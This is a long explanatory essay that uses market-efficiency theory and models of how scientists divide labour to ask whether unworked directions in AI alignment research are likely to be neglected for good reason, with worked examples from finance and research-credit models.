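# Conditions for market efficiency, and whether alignment research meets them

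## What would it mean for a research field to be efficient?

Market efficiency is an idea from financial economics about why bargains are scarce. Where many informed people look for profit, somebody has usually taken an easy gain before the next person notices it. People use the same reasoning outside finance when they dismiss a proposal with "if this were a good idea, someone would be doing it". Researchers apply it to research directions, which are lines of work larger than a project and smaller than a field. By this reasoning, other people have probably already considered and rejected a direction that nobody is working on.

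In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (2003), Burton Malkiel retells an economists' joke about efficiency. A finance professor and a student come across a $100 bill on the ground. When the student stoops to pick it up, the professor tells him not to bother, because a real $100 bill wouldn't be there. The joke is at the professor's expense, but the economist John Kay sides with him, arguing that people rarely drop banknotes, that others quickly pick them up, and that what looks like money on the pavement is probably litter. Malkiel has also drawn a milder moral, quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Hidden traps in investor thinking* (2021), that if there are any such bills, they will not be there for long.

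Both morals assume that the street is busy and that someone who walks past will recognise the banknote, be able to reach it and be allowed to keep it. If nobody can reach the note, for example because it is behind a locked gate, it can lie there for years.

### Prices, and what makes one efficient

A price is the amount at which the quantity of a good that people want to buy equals the quantity that others want to sell. It reflects supply and demand, not what the good ought to cost.

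In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys something in one market and simultaneously sells the same thing in another at a higher price. If a share trades at $50 in one city and $51 in another, the arbitrageur buys in the first, sells in the second and keeps a dollar, and these trades push the two prices together. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that this version needs no capital and carries no risk, while almost all real arbitrage needs capital and is usually risky. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can short-sell it, which means borrowing the share and selling it for, say, $50. If the price falls to $40, the trader buys the share back, returns it and keeps the $10 difference, less the cost of borrowing. Without short-selling, a sceptic who owns none of the shares has no way to trade on the belief that the price is too high.

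The efficient-market hypothesis relies on trades like these. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the economist John Cochrane explains that if a signal of high future value is missing from the price, competing traders buy on the signal and raise the price until the signal is no longer worth anything. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gives the standard definition of an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information.

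Fama saw that this statement was too general to test, so he made it more precise. Let Φ be the information available today, r the return on an asset over the next period, and E(r | Φ) the return that investors expect in equilibrium, given that information and the asset's risk. The excess return is z = r − E(r | Φ), and in an efficient market E(z | Φ) = 0. Fama calls this a "fair game". It means that no trading rule based only on Φ earns more, on average, than the normal return for the risk.

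That definition concerns the average price change, which is easy to confuse with the most likely one. Suppose a share trades at $100 the day before a company announces a trial result, with a 20% chance of rising by $20 and an 80% chance of falling by $5. The expected change is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. Anyone can predict that the share will probably fall, but nobody can make money on average by trading on that prediction. The price will move when the news arrives, and that move won't show that the earlier price was unreasonable.

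So the hypothesis is a claim about information, and it doesn't imply that prices are fair or traders wise. Cochrane once told a reporter that he thought markets were pretty efficient, and the reporter quoted him as saying that they were "self-regulating". A crash refutes efficiency only if people could have predicted it. Malkiel grants that markets made egregious mistakes during the internet bubble and that many participants may be quite irrational, but he denies that any investor could reliably have exploited the mistakes beforehand.

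The word *efficient* invites confusion because it also describes an economy that puts its resources to good use. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000) suggests that economists chose the term partly for that link. Fama's ideal was a market whose prices give firms accurate signals about where to invest. In research, people care much more about whether the right number of people work on a direction than about whether the direction is "correctly priced".

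Efficiency is also relative to what an observer knows. Malkiel (1992, quoted in Franzoni's 2026 lecture slides) defined a market as efficient with respect to a body of information if revealing that information to every participant would leave prices unchanged. Fama sorted the evidence by type of information. He found no important evidence against efficiency with respect to past prices or obviously public news, and limited evidence against it with respect to private knowledge. Share prices react strongly when inside information comes out, according to the Chicago Booth essay, so a market can be efficient relative to what an ordinary investor knows but not relative to what a company's chief executive knows.

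Efficiency comes in degrees. Fama called his own hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. Kay calls it 90 per cent true and thinks a few skilled searchers may find the other 10 per cent worth pursuing. The charity evaluator GiveWell also places markets on a spectrum of efficiency, and applies the idea to opportunities for doing good.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

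Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when a person can expect to outdo established institutions. It distinguishes three properties that people ordinarily conflate when they talk about "beating the system."

The market for shares in a large listed company is the usual example of efficiency. The shares trade heavily, traders can bet on a rise or a fall, and an ordinary observer cannot predict how the price will move on average.

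A system is inexploitable if nobody can knowably get much more than others of whatever the participants compete for, even if its prices are predictably wrong. Yudkowsky's example is Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up that raised $41 million, including $20 million from the venture firm Sequoia Capital. People on a technology forum almost unanimously predicted that it would fail, and they were right. The team sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The forum users could not profit from their prediction because nobody can short-sell a start-up's equity. In housing markets, likewise, buyers bid up a house that is clearly underpriced, but no comparable group of short-sellers pushes down the price of one that is clearly overpriced, so bad buys are much more common than bargains.

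Malkiel's working definition of efficiency is that investors cannot earn above-average returns without taking above-average risks. This is closer to inexploitability than to Fama's definition, in which prices fully reflect available information. Much of the disagreement over whether bubbles refute efficiency is about which of these two properties "efficiency" means.

A system is adequate if it turns resources into a stated good at a stated rate, so that no obvious, cheap gains of that kind remain. For example, the standard treatment for seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters, is half an hour in front of a bright lightbox, and it does not work for everyone. Yudkowsky wondered whether far more light would help, searched for a report of anyone trying it, found none, and strung up well over a hundred bulbs in his flat. He reports that this seems to have mostly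 cured his wife. One uncontrolled case is poor evidence about light, but it illustrates the question of adequacy. Anyone who thinks such a cheap and obvious experiment must already have been done, because so many patients would want the answer, is assuming that medical research is adequate.

Inexploitability involves a single unit, such as dollars or citations, while adequacy involves two units and a rate between them. A field is inexploitable in citations if no strategy a person could devise and carry out would knowably bring in many more citations than other people get. A health system might be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every obvious opportunity at that price has already been taken.

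A field can therefore be inexploitable when measured in one unit and badly inadequate when measured in another. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal in academic research, where people compete so hard for papers and grants that nobody has time for work that would bring neither. This competition is part of what stops researchers from making easy gains in the other unit.

The everyday inference "if this were a good idea, someone would be doing it" is sound only where the field is adequate by whatever measure "good" refers to. Inexploitability supports a weaker claim, that if this were an easy way to a career, someone would be doing it. People often establish the weaker claim and then assert the stronger one. It is just as easy to read too much into a field's flaws. Yudkowsky himself warns that a person can make up an inadequacy argument for almost anything, and that finding one stupid thing about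 a system proves little. Finance, for example, is broken in plenty of ways, but one still can't double one's money by trading large American shares.

### From markets to research

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi treated the market as a special case of coordination among independent people who adjust to one another. Traders do this by responding to prices, and scientists by responding to each other's published results. He compared scientists to helpers working on a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that someone else's move has made possible. He concluded that scientists who choose their own problems give science "the most efficient possible organization", provided that each makes the best contribution he can, which is a demanding condition.

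Term by term, the translation runs as follows.

| In a market | In a research field |
|---|---|
| Asset | Research direction |
| Price | Share of the field's people and money |
| Trader | Researcher or funder |
| Profit | Credit, salary or impact |
| Short-selling | No close counterpart; published criticism comes nearest |
| Settlement, when it becomes clear who was right | Evidence that the direction worked or failed |

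Let v(n) be the expected value of one more year of a researcher's time in a direction where n people already work, and suppose that v falls as n rises because early arrivals take the best problems. The field is efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot name a move from one direction to another that predictably gains value. In that case, v has the same value, λ, in every occupied direction, and v(0) is at most λ in every empty direction.

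That last clause states the banknote inference exactly. It means only that the first person to enter an empty direction would achieve no more there than one extra person would in a busy direction, and the empty direction may still have value. If the busy directions run short of good problems, λ falls, and an empty direction can become worth entering although nothing about it has changed. The inference also assumes that v falls from the start. If ten people sharing tools would each achieve more than one person working alone, v(0) can be below λ while v(9) is well above it, and the direction stays empty because nobody wants to go first.

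Researchers who move between research directions in search of credit will even out the credit available in each, but they will even out the impact only if credit follows impact.

The analogy with markets is weakest when it comes to price. A share price is a single public number that pools the opinions of optimists and pessimists and moves within moments of the news. A research field has no such number. We can count the people working on an idea, but if there are five, the count doesn't show whether a thousand others 've considered the idea and doubt it or have never heard of it. Polanyi gives an example from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the result and nobody thought it worth repeating.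 Polanyi learned this by asking them; an outsider searching the journals would have found no response. In his judgement the physicists missed nothing, so the lack of response did reflect an informed opinion, though no public number recorded it.

Traders also get both information and a financial motive from market prices, whereas scientists get information and motive from separate sources. On Polanyi's account, scientists get their information from published results and their motive from professional standards, by which colleagues judge whether work is plausible, valuable and original. These standards encourage conformity by requiring plausibility, but also dissent by requiring originality. A trader whose unpopular opinion turns out to be right makes money from the people who disagreed, while a scientist with an unpopular opinion must first get some of the people who disagree to accept the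 paper.

### Five conditions, and one field

Fama gave a set of conditions that would guarantee efficiency, and added that no real market meets them and that none needs to. For the banknote inference a looser list will do:

1. Informed independent actors: many people can judge the matter, and they decide separately.
2. Cheap action: acting on a judgement costs little compared with the gain.
3. Profit capture: whoever is right keeps a reward in proportion to how right they were.
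4. Two-sided betting: a person can gain from something being overrated as well as from its being underrated.
5. Fast settlement: it soon becomes clear, by a measure that everyone accepts, who was right.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its directions include interpretability, the attempt to understand what a model is computing by studying its internals, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. A direction is unworked if nobody, or almost nobody, is working on it.

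The number of people counted as working on a research direction depends heavily on how broadly it is defined, and almost any direction will look empty if the definition is narrow enough. The headline claim of the forum post *PSA* is that almost nobody is directly working on "superintelligent alignment", meaning how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Its two authors, who work on AI safety themselves, conceded that much of the field's other work aims at the same end less directly, and they replaced an earlier title that they had come to think needlessly provocative. A commenter counted work on supervision, interpretability, generalisation and adversarial testing as direct alignment work, and estimated that probably a few hundred people were doing it. The commenter agreed that most of the investment had gone into incremental improvements rather than methods that would scale indefinitely.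 The two sides disagree about how broadly to define the direction, but hardly at all about who is doing what.

AE Studio has built a strategy on rejecting the everyday inference. *The Neglected Approaches Approach* describes how the company, which has a background in brain-computer interfaces and data science, assembled a team to explore alignment directions that others neglect. If the field were efficient, neglect would be a poor guide to where the team should look. The strategy makes sense only if at least one of the five conditions fails badly enough to leave good directions unexplored, and if the team can tell those directions from the ones neglected for good reason.

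## Which conditions make a financial market efficient?

Fama's 1970 conditions for efficiency are much stricter than the five above: trading costs nothing, everyone gets all the available information free, and everyone agrees on what it implies for the price of each security, now and in the future. Under these conditions, the price has to equal the value everyone agrees on.

Fama presented these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and explained how a market might be efficient without each. High trading costs reduce the number of trades, but the remaining trades can still take place at well-informed prices. Information need only reach "sufficient numbers" of investors. Disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently value securities more accurately than market prices reflect. A missing condition is therefore only a potential source of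 inefficiency, so someone who finds that trading is expensive in a market still has to show that its prices are wrong.

### Who pays for the information?

"Sufficient numbers" of informed investors will exist only if becoming informed is worth the cost. Suppose that private research into a share costs $20, and that the trading gain from it is $100 times the fraction of traders who haven't done the research. The first trader to do it gains almost $100. When half the traders are informed, the gain is $50, which is still more than the cost. At 80% the gain is exactly $20, so the next trader has no reason to do the research, and the market settles with 80% of traders informed.

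Now suppose the price already reflects everything the research could reveal. The trading gain is then zero, so nobody pays the $20. But if nobody does the research, its findings can't get into the price.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this puzzle. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one whose return is u = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to returns, so they infer what they can about θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly because the supply of the risky asset also varies, and they can't observe that supply. A high price might mean that informed traders have learned that θ is high, or just that few shares are for sale.

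As more traders pay for information, paying for it becomes less attractive. Informed trading moves the price more, so uninformed traders can infer more about θ from the price for free. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed trader to profit from. The market reaches equilibrium when traders expect to do equally well whether or not they buy information, after accounting for its cost c.

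If the supply didn't vary, the market could never reach an equilibrium. If any traders paid for θ, their trades would reveal it exactly. Each of them could then do just as well without paying, so they would all stop. The price would then contain no information about θ, and anyone who paid a modest c would do better than everyone else, so people would start paying again.

With a varying supply there is a stable outcome, and Grossman and Stiglitz calculated how informative the price becomes. Let a measure how much traders dislike risk, and let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, which measures how much the research can reveal. As long as some traders but not all are informed, the squared correlation between the price and θ is

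ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

For example, if n = 1 and ac = 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89, so the price reflects about nine-tenths of the variation in θ. Doubling the cost of research lowers ρ² to 0.78. The variability of supply doesn't appear in the formula because a more variable supply hides more of θ, which makes research more profitable, and just enough extra traders take it up to cancel the effect. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove such results only for one type of attitude to risk and for normally distributed returns, so the exact cancellation may not hold under other assumptions. The conflict between spreading information and rewarding the people who find it is much more general.

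Grossman and Stiglitz said they wanted to redefine efficiency, not destroy it, and Fama accepted the correction. In 1991 he wrote that the strong version of his hypothesis requires information and trading costs to be zero, and that it is therefore "surely false". He preferred a weaker version, which he credited to Michael Jensen, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on more of it no longer exceeds the cost. He kept the strong version as a benchmark because it spared him from deciding what a reasonable cost would be. Under the weaker version, an efficient market can contain pricing errors, as long as they are too small to be worth correcting.

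All of this assumes that people who do the research keep some of the gain, a condition called profit capture. Where it fails, a mistake can survive even though many people recognise it. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Traders seem to have agreed, because Japanese asset prices rose sharply as soon as it became known that the bank would create more. Traders could make money by predicting what the bank would do, but not by knowing what it *should* do, and no outsider could take over the decision. Asset prices could therefore be efficient even though the policy they depended on was badly wrong.

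### What it costs to act

During the 2016 American presidential election, Yudkowsky noticed that Hillary Clinton's odds differed between two prediction markets. A contract that paid $1 if she won cost 60 cents on PredictIt, the only such market legally open to Americans, while prices on Betfair, a larger international market, implied an 80% chance that she would win. Someone with free access to both could have bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump for 20 cents on Betfair. Together the two contracts would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 whichever candidate won, a profit of 25%.

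Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheap Clinton contracts. PredictIt charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and limited each person to $850 per contract. He would also have owed 28% federal and 9.3% state income tax on any gain. He calculated that he could expect to make little more than $30.

A simple calculation gives a figure of that size, if Betfair's 80% is Clinton's true chance and a loss brings no tax relief. At 60 cents each, $850 buys about 1,417 contracts. If Clinton wins, the profit is $567, of which PredictIt takes $57. Taxes take $190 of the remaining $510, and the withdrawal fee takes another $68, which leaves $252. If she loses, the whole $850 is gone. The expected gain is 0.8 × 252 − 0.2 × 850, or about $31. Without fees and taxes, it would be about $283.

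The mispricing was real and public, but correcting it was hardly worth an afternoon's work. Fees reduce the profit on each dollar, so traders will leave a small mispricing alone but close a large one. A betting limit caps the total profit, so even a large mispricing may not be worth the time it takes to find, and no single well-informed person can bet enough to move the price very far. Yudkowsky concluded that without the taxes, fees and limits, other people would already have corrected the price.

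Costs like these discourage traders from correcting a price, whether it is too low or too high. If the Clinton contract had been 20 cents too expensive, the same fees would have discouraged people from betting against her.

### Betting against an overpriced asset

A ban on short-selling has a narrower effect, because it only stops traders from correcting prices that are too high. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary town, Boomville, where about 10,000 of the 100,000 houses come up for sale each year. Twenty thousand fools believe house prices there can only rise. Ten thousand hedge fund managers think the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. The fools bid against one another for the 10,000 houses until half of them give up.

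The price therefore depends on what the 10,000th most eager fool will pay. The managers can't lower it by declining to buy, because they weren't going to buy anyway. Adding another million well-informed managers wouldn't change the price.

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors cannot easily sell short, a share's price reflects the valuations of optimists and leaves out those of pessimists (summarised in CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns*, 2003). Suppose that 300 investors can each hold one share of a company that has issued 100. Their valuations are spread evenly between $50 and $150, so the average is $100. The most optimistic third end up with the shares, and the price is about $117. If greater disagreement spreads the valuations between $0 and $200, the price rises to about $133, even though the average is still $100. A buyer at that price can expect a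 poor return as the disagreement fades.

Tests of Miller's argument have given mixed results. The argument requires both disagreement and an obstacle to short-selling, and *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* points out that earlier tests had examined only one of the two. It tests both together and finds significant overvaluation among shares that had both, but no systematic overvaluation among shares that lacked either one. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* finds that shares on which analysts disagree more go on to earn higher returns, the opposite of what Miller would predict. The test that combines both conditions is closer to what Miller claimed, but the conflicting results are a reason not to treat his prediction as a law.

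Miller assumes that optimists don't consider what the pessimists who can't sell short might know. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) instead models traders who are fully rational. When a constraint blocks short sales by people who want to share risk, demand shifts upwards and the price rises, much as Miller would expect. When it blocks short sales by people with private bad news, the price carries less information and the asset looks more uncertain, which gives cautious buyers a reason to pay less. A ban on short-selling therefore makes prices less informative whether or not buyers allow for the missing pessimists, but it reliably raises prices only if buyers fail to do so.

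### Palm and 3Com

Most claims of mispricing lead to an unresolved dispute over whether the market or the economist's model of it is wrong. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes some cases where mispricing can be shown without a model. In one, 3Com, a profitable seller of computer network systems, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold a small part of Palm to the public and kept 95%. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, if the tax authorities approved. Shareholders would then receive about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned.

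A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares. It should have been worth more, because 3Com also had other businesses and over $10 a share in cash and securities. At the end of the first day's trading, a Palm share cost $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. It cost $81.81. At these prices, the market valued everything 3Com owned besides Palm at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion.

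The *Wall Street Journal* ran two articles about the mistake the next day and the *New York Times* ran one, but the implied value of 3Com's other businesses stayed negative for 47 trading days.

The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short-sell Palm. Short-sellers had to borrow Palm shares, and there is no central market for borrowing shares. The brokerage firms and institutions that controlled much of Palm's stock generally agreed not to lend it to short-sellers immediately after the sale. Where short-selling was possible, it remained extremely expensive, which Lamont and Thaler showed using the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price).

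Lamont and Thaler then searched for similar cases and found 18 between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent company sold part of a subsidiary and announced that it would distribute the rest. Six had clearly negative implied values like 3Com's, and three more were marginal. On paper, buying the parent and shorting the subsidiary earned an average of 10% a month. They cautioned that most people couldn't have earned those returns because shorting was difficult, although a few individuals did make money.

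Expensive short-selling explains why nobody corrected Palm's price, but not why anyone paid so much for Palm when 3Com offered the same shares more cheaply. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm stock at that price. Lamont and Thaler call such buyers "irrational" for want of a better word, and they think mispricing requires both irrational buyers and expensive short-selling. This fits Fama's remark about potential sources of inefficiency, since a missing condition lets a pricing error survive but doesn't cause it.

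The case is useful because so many of the other conditions were met. The information was in the newspapers, the potential profit was enormous, and there was an expected date by which the two prices would have to agree. The failure of one condition was enough to let a very crude pricing mistake last for more than two months.

Even after a trader borrows shares to short, the terms of the loan can change while the trade is open. *Short-Selling Risk* finds that shares that are riskier to short have less efficient prices and lower future returns. Obstacles to short selling can therefore distort prices even when short selling isn't banned.

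### Being right too early

Even a trader who is free to bet in either direction can run out of money before the price corrects. Shleifer and Vishny describe two futures contracts on German government bonds, which for simplicity they first treat as identical. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits DM6,500 with the exchanges. If both prices move to DM242,500, each exchange pays the trader DM2,500.

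Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000. The trader must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange DM5,000. The trade is now better than before, because the gap has doubled and the two prices still have to meet when the contracts expire. But a trader who can't raise the DM5,000 has to abandon the position at a loss.

Most professional traders also depend on other people's money. When a trade loses money, clients who don't understand the strategy in detail can't tell whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent. Shleifer and Vishny argue that it is reasonable for these clients to withdraw some of their money, even though the expected return on the trade has just gone up.

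In their model, an asset will certainly be worth 1 at the end. Pessimists push its price down, while arbitrageurs with funds of 0.2 buy it and keep the price at 0.9. When the pessimists become gloomier, the price falls to 0.76, and losses and withdrawals reduce the arbitrageurs' funds to 0.16. The arbitrageurs have to sell some of the asset at 0.76, even though anyone who bought it at that price and held it to the end would make a certain profit of 31%.

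In this example, withdrawals lower the price much less than the lack of fresh money does. The price would have been 0.80 if clients had topped the funds back up to 0.2, and about 0.77 if they had neither added nor withdrawn money. The first price is also lower, at 0.87 instead of 0.9, if the arbitrageurs think there is an even chance that the pessimism will deepen, because they then keep some money in reserve from the start.

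In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs make money on average and move prices towards the asset's true value, but they help least when prices are furthest from it. Traders with their own money don't depend on clients, and established funds keep their clients through a bad spell more easily than new ones do. If the price begins to recover, profits attract new money and can speed up the correction, so Shleifer and Vishny draw no general conclusion about whether dependence on past results makes markets more or less efficient.

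A fund can also impose a lockup, which forbids clients to withdraw for a fixed period. Clients want compensation for agreeing to one because they may be stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* fits a model to data on how often young hedge funds close and how long their lockups last. It estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. The figure falls to 0.8 among managers who survive the first year. These figures come from a model rather than direct observation, but they suggest that lockups reduce the pressure for early results without removing it.

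Shleifer and Vishny's argument also bears on the first condition, that there should be many informed and independent actors. They argue that the people who know enough to correct a price are usually few and highly specialised, whereas the classic picture of an efficient market has a huge number of traders, each taking a position so small that none of them is short of money. Specialists in the same strategy hold similar positions, so they lose money, and then clients, at the same time, and even dozens of them can fail to act independently. Outsiders with plenty of money usually lack the knowledge or reputation to take their place.

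An early and definite settlement date reduces this problem, and two of Lamont and Thaler's cases provide some evidence for this. For Palm and UBID, an online auction company, the negative implied value disappeared around the time the parent announced that it had tax approval and a date for distributing the shares. The announcement removed most of the risk that the distribution would never happen, and people who had been reluctant to bet against the error now knew when they would be paid. With only two such cases, other explanations remain possible.

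The errors that these failures allow differ in direction, size and duration:

| Condition | How it keeps prices accurate | Error that its absence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Informed independent actors | People who have studied an asset trade on what they know, and their mistakes partly cancel out. | The price omits information that nobody has gathered, or reflects a mistake that the experts share. It can be too high or too low. |
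| Cheap action | Traders close any gap that is larger than the cost of closing it. | Gaps persist in either direction, up to roughly the cost of trading, or beyond it where a limit caps the total profit. |
| Profit capture | Trading gains pay for the research behind them. | Nobody does the research, or people recognise a mistake and have no reason to correct it. |
| Two-sided betting | Sceptics sell borrowed shares and push an inflated price down. | Prices stay too high when buyers are overoptimistic, while buyers still correct prices that are too low. |
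| Fast settlement | Traders who are right get paid before their money or their clients' patience runs out. | Errors in either direction last longer, and correction is weakest when the errors are largest. |

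## What does a researcher gain by choosing the right direction?

A trader who notices an underpriced share before others do makes money, and makes more the larger the mispricing and the bet. University researchers work mostly for credit, meaning the recognition of their colleagues and the citations, jobs, grants and prizes that come with it. Companies add revenue as another reward. If researchers reliably earned credit for choosing the right direction, ambitious people would work on the good directions without being told to.

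### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. According to ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), that person gets a disproportionate share of the prestige, prizes and career opportunities, and those in second place get little or no recognition. This is why Newton and Leibniz fought over who invented calculus.

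The rule partly solves Grossman and Stiglitz's puzzle of who will pay for information that then becomes free to everyone, because scientists are rewarded for giving their findings away. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that recognition is the only property right a scientist has in a discovery. Hill and Stein (2025) begin *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* with that remark and then measure how much being first is worth.

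Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists must upload a structure before a journal will publish it, and the archive hides the data until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Two teams can therefore finish the same structure without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

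Losing carried real penalties, but the outcome was far from winner-take-all. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, which left it with 44% of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. The losing scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for novices.

The 822 biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey expected much worse. They put the citation penalty at 59% and the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, though the archive's records suggest that chance is about 3%. People choose projects based on what they expect, so the priority rule probably affects their choices more than the actual rewards would justify.

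Credit also depends on how well known the winner is. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one to the right answer took 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one took only 46%. Profit capture is therefore incomplete even in a field where questions have one right answer that colleagues can easily recognise.

These are rewards for finishing first on a problem that both teams were already working on. For a direction nobody is working on, the important effect of these rewards is on which problems people choose.

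### How ambition spreads people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that wanting the same prize can lead people to spread out across research directions instead of all choosing the one most likely to win it. People who care only about truth, he argued, may crowd together.

His example is a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. High-minded chemists each pick the better method, so they all use crystallography, and if only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it.

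In one version, Kitcher writes a method's chance of success as p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people using the method, p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. Suppose there are thirty chemists, p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.5 for both. If all thirty do crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of success. The best division is 16 on crystallography and 14 on model-building, which raises the chance to almost 90%.

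Now suppose the chemists care only about winning the prize for finding the structure. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so each person's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all thirty use crystallography, each has a 2% chance. The first to switch to model-building works on it alone and has a chance of almost 12%. Others follow until each person's chance is about 3% with either method, which happens when twenty use crystallography and ten build models. The community's chance of success is again almost 90%. In general, if k is large and the weaker method isn't too weak, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the methods' promise, so about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of the N people use the better one.

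This works because the first person to leave can achieve something alone. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. A few people accomplish very little with such a method, but as more join, the chance of success climbs quickly and then levels off. If each method needs nine people to reach its full promise, a chemist who is the only one to leave crystallography has about a 1% chance of the prize, compared with 2% for staying. Two who leave together have a 1.9% chance each. Three have 2.6% each, and others then gain by following them. Unless three can move at once, all thirty stay where they are. This is the earlier case of a direction that stays empty because nobody wants to go first. Kitcher's remedy is a lab director whose students have to move when the director does.

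Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success, which real scientists don't. He defends this as the usual kind of idealisation in theories of evidence, and thinks scientists do have a rough sense of when a method has too many or too few people working on it. He also accepts that things besides ambition, including perseverance and loyalty, lead scientists to spread out across methods. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists such as Alexander du Toit kept developing the idea of continental drift even though apparently rigorous physical arguments ruled it out. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled communities that mix mavericks with followers and found that the mavericks led the followers to produce more.

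In Kitcher's model, everyone who chose the right method has a chance at the prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, tries to explain the priority rule, under which scientists reward only the first discoverer, no matter how close the others were. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of dividing resources among research programmes for the benefit of society. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well where a second discovery of the same thing adds little. If scientists gave full credit for second discoveries, people would have a reason to join programmes that mostly repeat what others are about to find.

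### When colleagues recognise only half a success

Both arguments assume that equally valuable successes earn equal credit regardless of direction. A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Eight researchers choose between directions A and B. If anyone works on A, it succeeds with probability 0.9, and if anyone works on B, it succeeds with probability 0.2. A success earns one unit of credit, shared equally among the researchers who chose that direction.

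If all eight researchers are in A, each expects 0.9/8 = 0.1125. Anyone who moves to B alone expects 0.2, so one of them moves. A second person in B would expect only 0.1, less than the 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129 from staying in A, so the field settles with seven people in A and one in B.

Now suppose that few colleagues would recognise a success in B, perhaps because the methods are unfamiliar, and that such a success earns half a unit of credit. The person in B then expects 0.1 units and would do better by returning to A, which leaves B empty. An eighth person doesn't raise A's chance of success. If the two directions succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success therefore drops from 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 to 0.90. An observer who took B's emptiness as evidence against it would be wrong, because B's chance of success hasn't changed.

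The lone researcher in B stays as long as a success there earns more than about 56% of the credit that a success in A earns, so credit doesn't have to match value exactly to keep someone working on B.

In the example, a success in B earns credit even if A succeeds too. B would earn less if A and B were routes to the same discovery and only the first to arrive got credit. If each is equally likely to come first when both succeed, B earns credit with probability 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.11. This is just below 0.1125, so again nobody works in B. B should earn less according to Strevens's argument, because nine times out of ten a success in B would duplicate one in A. But one person in B would still have added two percentage points to the field's chance of success without lowering A's chance.

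Even when each success earns full, separate credit, A attracts more people than it needs. If there were also a direction C with a 0.12 probability of success, nobody would leave A for it, because each person's average share of the credit in A is 0.129. Yet moving one person from A to C would raise the chance of at least one success from 0.92 to about 0.93, since A would do just as well with six people. Researchers compare their *average* share of the credit in each direction, but the benefit to the field depends on what one more person adds.

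Having several people work in one direction isn't always wasteful. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that since any project may fail, society usually does better with several in parallel. It adds that similar scientists who choose similar projects are likely to duplicate one another's successes. Seven people working on A might therefore be well placed if each takes a different approach, since with the same approach they would mostly succeed or fail together.

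### When is it worth chasing a big problem?

In these examples everyone is equally able, and changing direction is free. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, drop both assumptions. In their model, scientists decide whether to leave their ordinary work and join a race to solve a problem that everyone considers important. A scientist who joins can expect to gain

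(V − xd) × h/H − F

where V is the prize for solving the problem first and F is the cost of getting started. The letter h stands for the scientist's "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, staff and contacts, and H is the total capital of everyone in the race. The term xd is the ordinary work that the racers together can expect to give up, and it rises with the problem's difficulty d.

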